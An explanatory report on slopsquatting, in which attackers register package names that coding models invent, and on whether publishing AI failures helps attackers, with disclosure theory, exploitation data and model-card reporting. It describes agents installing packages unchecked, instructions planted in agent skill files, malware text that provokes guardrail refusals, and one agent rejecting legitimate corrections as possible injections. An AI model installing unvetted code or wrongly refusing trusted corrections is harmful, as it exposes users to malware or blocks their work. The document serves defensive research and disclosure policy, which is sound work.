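Rate limits restrict how often someone can test the classifier. At ten attempts a day, the winning team in the phishing contest would have needed more than a month to make all its attempts. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) found that attackers' probing looks so different from normal use that simple monitoring can stop many existing attacks before they begin. But a rate limit doesn't stop a trick that works the first time, or someone who can test the software privately. Antivirus programs run on customers' own computers, so an attacker can buy a copy and test it without the developer noticing.

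Some age-check services limit retries or make people wait between attempts. This slows down a child trying out disguises, but also an adult with a poor camera or bad lighting. Many of the services Ofcom studied had no appeals process, and only six of the 32 supplied figures on successful appeals, so there is no good estimate of how many adults the checks wrongly shut out.

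## How do attackers use the false names that coding assistants invent?

Coding assistants sometimes recommend software that doesn't exist. An attacker who notices an invented name can publish malware under that name, so that the next person who follows the recommendation installs it. The attack works only if the model keeps inventing the same name.

### From an invented name to installed malware

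Programmers build much of their software from packages, which are ready-made code for jobs such as drawing charts or reading PDF files. They download packages from public registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, usually by typing a command that includes the package's name. The registry supplies whatever someone has published under that name, and the package can run its own code during installation. Churilov (2026) notes in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* that anyone with an email address can publish a package, and that neither PyPI nor npm reviews first-time uploads.

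Researchers call it a package hallucination when a language model recommends a package that doesn't exist. At first the error is only a nuisance, because the install command fails. But if an attacker registers the name and uploads a malicious package, the same command will install it for the next person who gets that recommendation.

Park's report for the security company Trend Micro, *Slopsquatting*, credits the software developer Seth Larson with naming this attack slopsquatting. The word is a play on typosquatting, in which attackers register misspellings of popular package names. Slopsquatters rely on the model's errors rather than people's typing errors, so they would gain nothing if the model stopped inventing names.

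### How often does the same name come back?

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, ran the first large study of package hallucinations. They gave 16 models programming tasks in Python and JavaScript, half real questions from Stack Overflow and half based on descriptions of popular packages. The models produced 576,000 code samples. The researchers collected the names of the packages that the code needed, partly by asking the models, and checked them against lists of all packages on PyPI and npm.

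The models named packages 2.23 million times, and 19.7% of the time the package didn't exist. The average rate was 5.2% for the commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open ones. The models invented 205,474 different names. Only 13% of the invented Python names were within two characters of a real package's name, so few were simple misspellings, and an attacker would have had trouble guessing most of them without using a model.

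Spracklen and colleagues tested whether the errors were random by taking 500 questions that had produced an invented name and asking each one ten more times. The same name reappeared all ten times for 43% of the questions and never for 39%.

A model can invent the same name repeatedly because that name is its most likely answer, rather than a result of random choice. Making the model always choose the most likely next word therefore reduces invented names only a little. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), this lowered the average rate of invented package names for Python from 24.7% to 19.3%.

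### What a repeated name is worth

An attacker can expect to infect N × r × c people through one invented name. N is the number of people who ask the model the relevant question, r is the chance that the name appears in an answer, and c is the share of people who then install the package without noticing anything wrong.

Suppose 1,000 people ask the question and 2% of those who see the name install the package. The repeat test gives the shares in the second column, and the 50% in the third is a guess:

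| Invented name | Share of names | Chance of recurring (r) | People who see it | People infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurs every time | 43% | about 100% | 1,000 | 20 |
| Recurs sometimes | 18% | 50% | 500 | 10 |
| Never recurs | 39% | about 0% | 0 | 0 |

An attacker who registers a name after seeing it once can expect 0.43 × 20 + 0.18 × 10 = 10.4 infections, or about 20 if the name reliably recurs. The attacker would infect almost nobody if the model made just as many mistakes but invented a different name each time.

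The example assumes that everyone words the question identically, as the researchers did in the repeat test. Real users word it differently, so r is probably lower. But the attack is cheap. Churilov spent about $1,160 on a survey that found 2,282 invented names, or roughly 50 cents each, and registering a package is free.

### Newer models and agents

Churilov put the questions from the 2024 study to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, released between October 2025 and March 2026. Newer models have since overtaken them. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist, about the same as for the commercial models of 2024. DeepSeek's open-weight model was no longer worse than the rest. Small models still seem to do worse, since *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses* reports an average of 24.7% across eight models, some of them tiny.

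All five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 names, so a malicious package with one of those names could reach customers of four companies. But an attacker can't register all of these names. PyPI's security team told Churilov that its rules left 41 names open to registration, a little over a third of the PyPI names on an earlier version of the list.

These models answered from memory, whereas coding agents can check a registry before they install anything. In 2025, Park found that agents invented roughly half as many names as models working alone. An agent with live access to documentation and web search invented even fewer, but it still made some up. Park ran the agents by hand on only ten tasks, chosen because they had caused the most errors, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

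More recent coding agents often check the package registry when they add packages. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, studied two agents, one running Claude Opus 5.5 and the other DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Both usually added Python and JavaScript packages with commands that query the registry. In Java projects, the Claude agent checked the registry before writing its list of packages in 24 of 30 runs, and the DeepSeek agent did so in 14 of 30. The study measured how often agents chose outdated versions of popular packages, so it doesn't give a rate of invented names for current agents.

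A more basic weakness of a registry lookup is that it catches an invented name only while nobody has registered it, when trying to install it would do no harm. Once an attacker publishes a package under that name, the lookup finds the package and the agent installs it.

A programmer may notice an odd package name before installing it, but agents often remove this check by installing packages without asking, as *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) points out. Models make the same kind of error with code repositories. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026), models named the wrong owner for 92% of recently popular repositories, and some coding assistants then tried to download code from the wrong address.

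### Harmless packages that people downloaded

Two researchers tested the idea by registering invented names themselves. One of them, Bar Lanyado, published an empty package called huggingface-cli, which had more than 30,000 downloads in three months, according to the security company Aikido. The Chinese company Alibaba copied the command for installing it into the instructions for one of its projects.

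Not all of those downloads came from people following a model's advice. Automated systems download packages too. And huggingface-cli was also a real command that came with a differently named package, so some programmers could have guessed the wrong package name without AI.

The other test involved agents. In January 2026, Charlie Eriksen of Aikido registered the name of a nonexistent package, react-codeshift, which a model had apparently made up by blending the names of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traced the name to a batch of 47 AI-written "skills", which are instruction files for agents. Other people had copied the files without checking them, and by then 237 code repositories contained instructions for agents to install the package.

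A new npm package normally gets 60 to 100 downloads on its first day, from security scanners and services that copy the registry, and then none. This one kept getting one to four a day. Eriksen attributes these later downloads to agents following the instructions, which is plausible, though download counts can't confirm it. The package was empty, so it harmed nobody.

### Have criminals done it?

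In the best-documented cases, no one has shown that a victim installed malware because a model had recommended an invented name, which would be the clearest proof of a criminal attack.

Churilov provides the closest evidence of how attackers use these names. Of the 2,282 package names that the five models invented in April 2026, people had registered 25 by early November. One package had contained malware, which npm removed. Two were empty, and Churilov didn't inspect the contents of the other 22. Researchers or defenders may have registered some of the names to keep attackers from using them.

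The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware until the registries removed it. But the attackers may not have got those names from a model. More than half of the 104 names that all five models invent are one character away from a real package's name, so an ordinary typosquatter could choose the same ones.

Security companies sometimes apply the label "slopsquatting" more loosely. In August 2026, OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* described a large campaign on npm, but its text says only that the names appeared to be slopsquatted "or randomly generated". Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* covers the same campaign without connecting the names to AI. It describes an attacker who automatically combined a few recurring terms with other words, which suggests that the attacker's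 own program made up the names.

PhantomRaven, another campaign that commentators have linked to slopsquatting, began stealing programmers' passwords and access keys in August 2025. Koi Security, which discovered it, counted 126 malicious packages, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Npm Malware Uses Invisible Dependencies to Infect Dozens of Packages* gives a total of 86,434 downloads. We can't tell from that total how many of the downloads, if any, began with a model's recommendation.

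### Who should see the list of names?

Spracklen and colleagues withheld their list of invented names because attackers could have used it. They share it with verified researchers on request, and they reported their findings to OpenAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral AI. They also chose not to register any of the names as a test, because they thought even an empty package would mislead people and undermine PyPI's integrity. Lanyado and Eriksen evidently disagreed, and registering a name does at least keep an attacker from taking it.

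The researchers published their questions and code, so anyone can produce a new list of invented names. Withholding the original list makes an attack slightly more work but can't prevent it.

On 29 April 2026, Churilov sent the list privately to PyPI's security team and the security company Socket. The next day it went into a public repository by mistake, and it stayed there until November. This made it possible to compare published and unpublished names. People had registered 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, about 1% of each.

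The result is reassuring, but the study had so few published names that it could reliably detect only a large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10%. Few people may have known about the list, since one archived copy had just 20 downloads. A list that made the news might attract more attackers. The latest version of Churilov's paper prints no invented name that an outsider could register.

### What registries, developers and users can do

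Registries can block names that models often invent, which is a good reason to give registries a list of those names privately. npm already keeps control of some names after removing malware, to prevent reuse. But a registry can't sensibly block every invented name, because models produce thousands and many would suit a legitimate new package.

Model developers can reduce these errors through retraining. Spracklen and colleagues retrained a small DeepSeek model on answers that contained only real packages, and its rate of invented names fell from 16.1% to 2.7%. But its score on a standard coding test also fell, from 51% to 25%, a loss few programmers would accept. A less drastic method is to give the model information about real packages along with the question. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses*, this cut the average rate of invented Python package names from 24.7% to 11.5%.

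*PackMonitor* (2026) goes further and prevents a model from writing any package name that isn't on PyPI's list. This blocks names that don't exist, but an attacker can add an invented name to the list by registering it. Spracklen and colleagues suggest that a list of well-known, trusted packages would be safer, though someone would have to keep it up to date and it would exclude many legitimate packages.

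Users who check only that a package exists can still install the wrong one. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four names that researchers had given as examples of model inventions, and all four were on PyPI. A model may suggest one of them, tabula, for extracting tables from PDF files, but that package is an unrelated text-formatting tool last updated in 2012. The right package is tabula-py. It is more useful to check who published a package, what it does and how long it has existed.

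When a model recommends a package from memory, the package's age is a particularly good clue to whether the model invented the name. If the package is newer than the model's training data, the model can't have learned about it, so the names match either by coincidence or because an attacker registered the name as a trap. This test fails if an attacker registered the name earlier, to exploit an older model that made the same mistake.

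Software can automate such checks. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* found that models which install a malicious package unprompted can often recognise the danger when asked to look for it. A short security instruction, together with a program that checks each package's name, source and version before installation, closed most of the gap between recognising the danger and avoiding it. Other tools block packages listed in a database of known malware, so they can't stop a new one until someone has reported it.

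Sharma and colleagues' tool acts earlier, when an agent lists the packages a project needs. It rejects any that are missing from the registry or out of date, and sends the agent corrections. The DeepSeek agent sometimes treated these corrections as possible instructions planted by an attacker, and in two runs it never accepted them. The Claude agent did not do this, because its software identified the messages as coming from a trusted source.

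## Does publishing a failure help attackers more than defenders?

Spracklen and colleagues kept their list of invented package names from the public, whereas Skylight announced, before telling Cylance, that it could fool the company's antivirus product. Publishing a failure can show attackers what to exploit, but it can also get the failure fixed and help the people it harms. Which effect is larger depends mainly on who already knows about the failure and how quickly someone can repair it.

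### When secrecy works

Programmers who share their code openly like to say that there is "no security through obscurity", because outsiders who can inspect a system help to find and repair its faults. Soldiers keep their defences secret because "loose lips sink ships". In 2004, the legal scholar Peter Swire argued that each side is right in some circumstances. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises the argument, which sorts disclosures by how much they help each side:

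| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

A street map belongs in the public domain category, since everyone already has one. A map of a minefield is a military secret because publishing it would help attackers cross but teach nothing to the army that laid the mines. A flaw in a popular open-source program fits the open source category if attackers would have found it anyway and many programmers can help fix it. Details of a new kind of attack may call for information sharing, in which defenders warn one another but try to keep the details from attackers.

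Swire also argued that secrecy works best against a first attack and much less well when attackers can easily probe a defence many times. Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a blog post about a draft of the article, mentions a variable, L, for how much an attacker learns from each attempt. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of revealing a weakness, an attacker who can try 500 times has about a 99% chance of finding one (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰).

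A chatbot user can easily send 500 requests, so a developer can't expect a refusal gap to stay secret for long. But the police can keep the error rates of their face recognition software secret for years, because the public can't run searches on it.

### What decides the balance

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, consider the same question for AI research. They first ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from other attackers. They reject the argument, sometimes made by researchers, that publishing does no harm because a rival team will soon publish the same thing. They suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

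A publication helps attackers only if they can use what they learn from it. Some publications contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without money, equipment or expertise. Knowledge meant for defence can also help attackers. For example, a detector's design may show them how to avoid it.

Publishing a failure does defenders little good if they already knew about it or nobody can fix it. Even a good fix has to reach the people who need it. A website's owner can protect every visitor by changing the code once, but a fix that requires millions of people to replace their locks or change their habits will spread slowly.

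The attackers who gain most from a publication are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to make it, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Suppose 10 experts, 200 competent programmers and 5,000 novices would like to exploit a failure. The experts can find it without help. A paper that explains the method helps the programmers, but the novices can't follow it. If the researchers also release a tool that anyone can run, they help the novices too. What researchers include can therefore matter more than whether they publish.

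### A rough calculation

Suppose ten people already exploit a failure, and each does one unit of harm a week. If the failure stays secret, the developer takes 50 weeks to discover and fix it, and the attackers do 10 × 50 = 500 units of harm in that time. If publication attracts 90 more attackers, all 100 together do 100 units a week, so publication reduces the total harm only if it gets the failure fixed in less than five weeks.

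The result changes if more people already know about the failure. With 50 attackers at the start, secrecy would allow 2,500 units of harm. Publication would raise the weekly harm to 140 units, but the total would still be lower than under secrecy if the fix came within about 18 weeks.

Suppose K people already exploit the failure and N more would start because of the publication. If the fix takes S weeks under secrecy and P weeks after publication, publication reduces the harm when P ÷ S is less than K ÷ (K + N).

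Coordinated disclosure, which means telling the developer privately before telling the public, is often better than either option. If a private report gets the failure fixed in ten weeks, the original ten attackers do only 100 units of harm. This works only if the developer acts on the report, so researchers often set a deadline after which they will publish anyway.

In the model, all attackers do equal harm and a fix protects everyone at once. The second assumption is often wrong even for ordinary software.

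### Why AI researchers shouldn't simply copy software security

In 2019, OpenAI delayed the full release of its GPT-2 language model over concerns about misuse. Two master's students built and published their own version to show that the delay was pointless. One of them told Shevlane and Dafoe that delays in publishing software flaws often last only about a month.

Shevlane and Dafoe thought the comparison with software flaws was misleading. Programmers can often fix a software flaw completely within weeks, and many computers install the fix automatically. Other weaknesses are much harder to remove. When a researcher published a weakness in master-key locks in 2003, the only fully effective remedy was to stop using master keys. Criminals have used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and people can't easily stop relying on voices to recognise one another. Shevlane and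 Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases.

They were writing mainly about research that gives people new abilities, such as generating text. A model's failure is more like a software flaw, because the developer can change the model. But changing the model seldom removes the failure completely. Retraining a small model to invent fewer package names halved its score on a coding test, and models recalibrated in low-resource languages still let some harmful requests through. Publishing a model's failure is therefore probably safer than publishing a new way to cause harm, but riskier than publishing a software flaw that has a complete fix.

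### When the exploiter runs the model

Shevlane and Dafoe focus on outsiders who learn something from a publication. In an appendix, they extend the analysis to people who use a technology negligently or care more about other goals than about its risks. That description fits the police chiefs who lowered their face recognition threshold. But these users don't need to learn about the failure from a publication, because they already have the error rates.

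In the calculation above, an organisation that exploits its own model is a single attacker, so K is 1. If outsiders can't use the failure, N is 0, and K ÷ (K + N) equals 1. Publication then reduces the harm if it leads to a repair even a week sooner. Secrecy only hides the failure from the people harmed and from the regulators and courts that could help them. The UK's data protection regulator, for example, learned of the police software's bias more than a year after the police chiefs did.

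The people who can act on such a disclosure also differ from the defenders in the framework, who mostly look for technical solutions. A rejected job applicant can sue the employer but can't retrain its model. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave out benefits of publication other than security, such as greater civilian control over science. For a biased police database or hiring model, public control may be the main benefit.

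Swire's later work helps explain why organisations keep such failures secret. In an abstract quoted in *Swire on Disclosure, Redux*, he argues that the incentive to disclose depends on two largely independent factors, whether disclosure improves security and whether it benefits the organisation. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* gives trade secrets as an example of the second factor. An organisation may therefore hide an error rate to avoid lawsuits or bad publicity but give security as the reason.

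Security is sometimes a good reason to withhold details. An insurer that explained exactly what its fraud detector looks for would help people write fraudulent claims. But the insurer could publish how often the detector delays honest claims, and which customers this affects, without revealing what the detector looks for.

Even published error rates can help people misuse a model. A landlord who wants to exclude foreign tenants, and can buy a scam filter but not test one, could read a comparison of filters and choose the one that most often blocks honest messages from second-language writers. But tenants and regulators could also learn about the filter's bias from the comparison, which would make it harder for the landlord to claim ignorance.

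### Four failures compared

The same questions lead to different decisions for four of the best-documented failures:

| Failure | Would exploiters know anyway? | Could they use it? | Is there a fix? | Would the fix spread easily? | Best course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition error disparity | The police already know | The police could; outsiders can't change the threshold | Partial: a stricter threshold or better software | Yes, police chiefs can order it nationally | Publish the error rates in full |
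| Refusal gap between languages | Often, by trial and error | Yes, with little skill | Partial | At once for hosted chatbots, but not to downloaded copies | Tell the developer, then publish rates without the prompts |
| Refusals provoked by malware | Yes, attackers already try it | Yes | Yes, treat a refusal as a reason to escalate | Slowly, since each security team must change its tools | Publish the problem and the fix, but not effective wording |
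| Invented package names | Yes, at about 50 cents a name | Yes, registration is free | Partial: registries can block common names | Yes, through a few registries | Publish the rates and send the names to registries |

The case for publication is clearest for the police database, because outsiders could do almost nothing harmful with its error rates. The case would be weaker for an automated passport gate, for example, where an impostor might benefit from knowing which groups the software confuses most often. The gate's operator could justify delaying publication briefly while it raised the match threshold, but not hiding the problem from its regulator.

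When a chatbot refuses harmful requests less often in some languages, publishing the refusal rates tells honest speakers of those languages that it protects them less, and puts pressure on the developer to close the gap. Abusers can find the larger gaps themselves, so the rates save them only some effort. Whether publishing helps defenders more depends on how easily abusers could find the gap without it. If a gap appeared only in a rare combination of language and topic, and the answers were dangerous, even naming the language could do more harm than good until the developer had closed the gap.

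Security teams need to know that malware can provoke a refusal from an AI model, because many of them have to change their own tools. Attackers have used this trick since at least June 2026, so secrecy would mostly leave defenders uninformed. Secrecy would be easier to justify for a trick that attackers hadn't discovered and nobody could fix. The text that traps a guardrail in an endless analysis is closer to that kind of trick, because it is hard to filter out and can stop an agent from working even when the guardrail fails closed.

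A list of invented package names is most useful to an attacker before the registries have blocked them. Sending the list to the registries first gives them time to block the names, and publishing it once they have done so would do little harm. If the registries refused to act, the case for publishing would be stronger, because programmers and security tools could at least check for the names themselves. PyPI's rules left some of the names open to registration.

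### Attacks before and after disclosure

Software flaws provide a better test of the theory than AI failures do, because security companies have recorded attacks on software for years. A zero-day attack exploits a flaw that isn't yet public. *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013) summarises the pair's 2012 study, in which they searched records from 11 million computers for malicious files that had appeared before the flaws they exploited became public. They found 18 such flaws, including 11 that nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks.

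Attackers had exploited these flaws for an average of 312 days before disclosure. After disclosure, the number of malware variants that exploited them rose by a factor of up to 100,000. Of the other flaws that attackers eventually exploited, 42% came under attack within 30 days of disclosure.

Secrecy had failed to protect the early victims for about ten months. But before publication, attackers had used 15 of the 18 flaws against fewer than 1,000 of the computers, and far more attacks followed it. The study counted different malicious files, not victims, to measure this increase, and it didn't measure how many attacks the resulting patches prevented. Bilge and Dumitras noted that software companies fix flaws sooner when they are public or soon will be. They left open whether faster fixes are worth the extra attacks.

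Newer data show that many attacks still start long after publication. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) groups flaws by when the security company found the earliest evidence of an attack. Its counts cover only flaws that attackers are known to have exploited:

| First evidence of an attack | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 29% | 23% |
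| 1–31 days after | 9% | 15% |
| 32–365 days after | 26% | 32% |
| More than a year after | 36% | 30% |

The top row combines attacks that began before publication, which publication can't have caused, with attacks that began on the same day, which it may have caused. Publication probably helped the attackers in the second row, who struck within a month. Later attackers probably used published information too, but they also chose targets that had gone unrepaired for months or years.

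*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the median time from a flaw's publication to the first known attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. However, attackers exploited only about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, about as many as in earlier years, even though researchers were publishing many more. For every 100 flaws published, VulnCheck added only 1.4 to its list of exploited flaws. Attackers may exploit some of the rest later.

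Studies of more serious or exposed flaws find much shorter delays. Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, reports that the security company Rapid7 found an average delay of three days for high-severity flaws in the third quarter of 2026. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) finds that, of 332 exploited flaws that attackers could reach over the internet, 36% were attacked within a day of publication.

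Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that Google's estimate of the average time to exploit a flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus 1 in 2024 and minus 7 in 2025, which means that attacks in 2025 began, on average, a week before a patch was available. A few long-running zero-day attacks can pull such an average down. For example, if attackers exploit three flaws five days after the patch and a fourth 60 days before it, the average is about minus 11 days. The negative figure is evidence that attackers often find flaws without help, but it doesn't show that publication made them faster.

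Other evidence does suggest that attackers benefit from what defenders publish. Google's researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, and attributed the rise to fast attacks on flaws that were already public (Greig, 2026, *Google*). One group exploited a flaw in BeyondTrust's software within four days of disclosure, and five more groups followed within a week.

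Defenders are usually slower than attackers. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*, gives a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit. If attackers need three days to exploit a flaw, publishing it with its patch can leave many organisations exposed for months. This is less of a problem for a hosted chatbot, which the developer can update for everyone at once, than for security tools that many companies have set up in their own way.

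### How quickly do people reuse published AI failures?

There is much less data on model failures than on software flaws. After Churilov's list of invented package names was accidentally published, there was no visible rush to register the names, and Talos found only nine scripts that reused the comment from FRUITSHELL. Both cases suggest that attackers reuse model failures more slowly than serious software flaws, but the samples are small.

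Garrity also counted 28 exploited flaws in AI products in the first half of 2026. These were ordinary software flaws in tools for building and running AI systems, so they provide little evidence of how quickly people exploit a model's errors.

### When AI systems find the flaws

Keeping a flaw secret makes more sense if nobody else is likely to find it. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* reports on a 2017 study by the research organisation RAND, which concluded that different groups rarely discovered the same zero-day flaw. AI systems may have made such overlap more common, because many people can now run similar models on the same code.

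The developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, now treat flaws found with AI as already public. Their reason, quoted in Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*, is that several researchers find such flaws at once, "often on the same day". They still ask people not to post working demonstrations publicly. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, called a private list for these reports a waste of time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*. iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* reports that in May 2026, a flaw that could give an ordinary user full control of a Linux computer was disclosed early because more than one researcher had found it.

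A patch can also reveal the flaw it fixes, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program. Silvanovich (2026) explains in *Policy and Disclosure* that language models have made this process so fast that Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, now assumes attackers may find the flaw almost as soon as the patch appears. Withholding details of the flaw after the patch is released can create "a false sense of secrecy".

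Some organisations have responded by shortening the period of secrecy. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the company's usual 90-day disclosure deadline to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others. According to Zorz's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026), the change applies from 2027 and was made because of the growing risk that someone else will find the same flaw.

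A higher risk of rediscovery favours a shorter deadline. If others have a 5% chance of finding a flaw in any month, the flaw has an 86% chance (0.95³) of staying secret for three months. If the monthly chance is 40%, it has a 22% chance of staying secret for three months, but a 60% chance of staying secret for one.

Others still see a need for some secrecy. *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (Fox, 2026), written for the software company Red Hat, argues that AI's speed doesn't remove the need for a process based on human trust. OpenAI's plan for flaws found by AI lets the people who maintain the affected software decide who learns about a flaw first (Zorz, 2026, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response*).

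AI has also increased discoveries of flaws more clearly than attacks so far. Of 1,061 flaws that Garrity could attribute to AI-assisted discovery, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, about the same proportion as for flaws in general. But this sample includes only flaws that researchers reported, not any that criminals found with AI and kept secret. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports what Google called the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a working zero-day exploit.

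AI probably weakens secrecy about model failures similarly when anyone can query the model. Researchers have already used programs to easily collect invented package names and to find texts that provoke refusals. But an AI system can't test a hiring model or police database that it can't access. Automated discovery therefore does least to expose failures that deployers keep to themselves, and secrecy about those failures often protects whoever exploits them.

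### The case for publishing

Supporters of publication can argue that secrecy mostly keeps information from the people a model harms, rather than from attackers. Attackers have a strong incentive to look for failures and can often test a model cheaply. The people harmed may not know that a model was involved in the decision. Someone with a wrongly rejected application or an unexpected visit from the police can challenge the decision more effectively with evidence that the model often makes that mistake.

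Private warnings also reach only the defenders the researcher can identify. Swire thought that disclosure is most useful when there are many outside users, no way to reach only the friendly ones and no central authority that can make them adopt a defence. The security teams, schools and employers that use AI systems fit this description fairly well.

Publication also puts pressure on developers and deployers. Cylance released a patch three days after Skylight published its findings, while for more than a year before the results came out, the police kept using software they knew was biased. These are only two cases, but Bilge and Dumitras found the same incentive among software companies.

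### The case for withholding details

Supporters of secrecy can reply that a failure experts already know about may still be new to thousands of less skilled attackers. The large increase in attacks after disclosure suggests these attackers matter. They may also act before defenders can. A developer under pressure may rush out a patch that blocks the published example but leaves similar ones working, as the cookery website did when it stopped counting onions and garlic.

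Publication also can't be undone once attackers have copied a working example, whereas a researcher who withholds the example can still release it later. This is a good reason to wait when it is unclear whether attackers or defenders would benefit more, provided the researcher tells the developer and sets a deadline. The argument is much weaker when the only party asking for more time benefits from the failure.

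Researchers can often satisfy both sides by publishing how common a failure is, whom it harms and how to fix it, while withholding working examples. Error rates are usually enough to warn people and prompt an investigation, but an attacker gains more from a tested text or a list of names. Developers and trusted researchers still need the examples to check the results and repair the model.

This compromise doesn't work when knowing the idea is enough to exploit the failure. A journalist can't explain that police officers play pop songs to get videos removed without telling other officers how to do it. But several officers already knew the trick, and reporting it brought the videos more viewers and put the officers under investigation. Publicity can therefore discourage misuse even when it teaches the method, as long as people can identify whoever uses it, so it would do less to deter an anonymous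 malware author.

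## What do developers, researchers and the law disclose, and what do they withhold?

Publishing error rates while withholding working examples requires someone to measure the rates and agree to release them. Developers have had a template for reporting error rates since 2018, but their recent documents follow it only partly. Researchers have proposed ways to report failures that developers miss or leave out. New laws require some disclosure, mostly about catastrophic risks.

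### What a model card should contain

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) asked developers to release each model with a model card, a one- to two-page record of what the model is for and how well it works. For a classifier, the card would give the false positive and false negative rates for each relevant group of people, along with the threshold and the reason for choosing it. The paper recommended listing every error rate and explaining which ones the developer had tried to reduce, because people care about different errors. The operator of a surveillance system, for example, may worry most about misses, while the people under surveillance worry about false alarms.

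They also wanted results for combinations of groups. In 1976, a court rejected a lawsuit that accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges reasoned that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for its factories. But the secretaries were white and the Black factory workers were men. In the test of the British police software, a single error rate for all Black subjects would likewise have hidden how much higher the rate was for Black women.

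"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes two sample cards. One covers a program that detects smiles in photographs. When the program classified an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than it was for other groups. The other card covers Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier. Its first version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", but the fifth did much better, so a card can soon become out of date.

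Mitchell and colleagues intended model cards partly for people harmed by a model, who could use them to seek a remedy. However, they acknowledged that a card is only as reliable as whoever writes it. They doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones, so they also recommended outside audits.

### What the 2026 cards report

Chatbot developers now publish longer documents, sometimes called system cards because they cover a model's safeguards as well as the model itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, has more than 200 pages. Anthropic tested harmful and harmless requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. When used as it is in other companies' software, without added instructions, the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of the harmful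 requests and refused none of the harmless ones. With the instructions that Anthropic adds on its own website, the figures were 99.53% and 0.34%.

Some of these results are unflattering. Without added instructions, the new model did slightly worse on harmful requests than Claude Opus 5, which scored 96.34%. It responded appropriately from start to finish in 60% of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 94% on the website. An abuser could learn from this which version is weaker, but companies that build on the model can also see why they need to add safety instructions. The tests left out further safeguards that Anthropic adds in normal use.

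The main results for harmful requests pool all seven languages, so they can't show whether the model refuses less often in some languages than in others. If the test had the same number of requests in each language, the model could respond harmlessly 96% of the time in six languages and 86.7% in the seventh, and the average would still be 94.67%. Harmful answers would then be more than three times as common in the seventh language as in the others. The seven languages also don't include Somali or any of the West African languages in which other researchers found large gaps. Anthropic also tests political even-handedness and bias in question answering, but neither test measures whether the model refuses equally harmful requests about different groups at the same rate.

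Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) is much shorter and gives automated safety results only as changes from the previous model. The multilingual safety score, for which lower is better, rose by 5.4 percentage points. Google calls this a slight regression, but the card omits the starting score, so readers can't calculate the relative increase. A rise from 1% to 6.4% would mean more than six times as many failures, while a rise from 40% to 45.4% would mean about 14% more. The card also doesn't name the languages. Readers can't add up the changes across cards, because Google has revised its tests and warns that the results aren't comparable.

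Google DeepMind says its staff reviewed the failures and found that the overwhelming majority were either false positives or not egregious. Outsiders can't check this without examples or an absolute error rate. Google's earlier *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reported safety in the same way.

Developers can also publish a model card late. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one, although it had promised at an international summit to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations. Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that a card was coming.

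Two papers from August 2026 propose stricter reporting templates. One, *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem*, describes the fairness reporting in ordinary model cards as "encouraged but general". It recommends "fairness cards" that report refusals, how the developer scored the answers and how much the results vary between runs. With that information, outsiders could tell whether a small gap between groups was likely to be due to chance.

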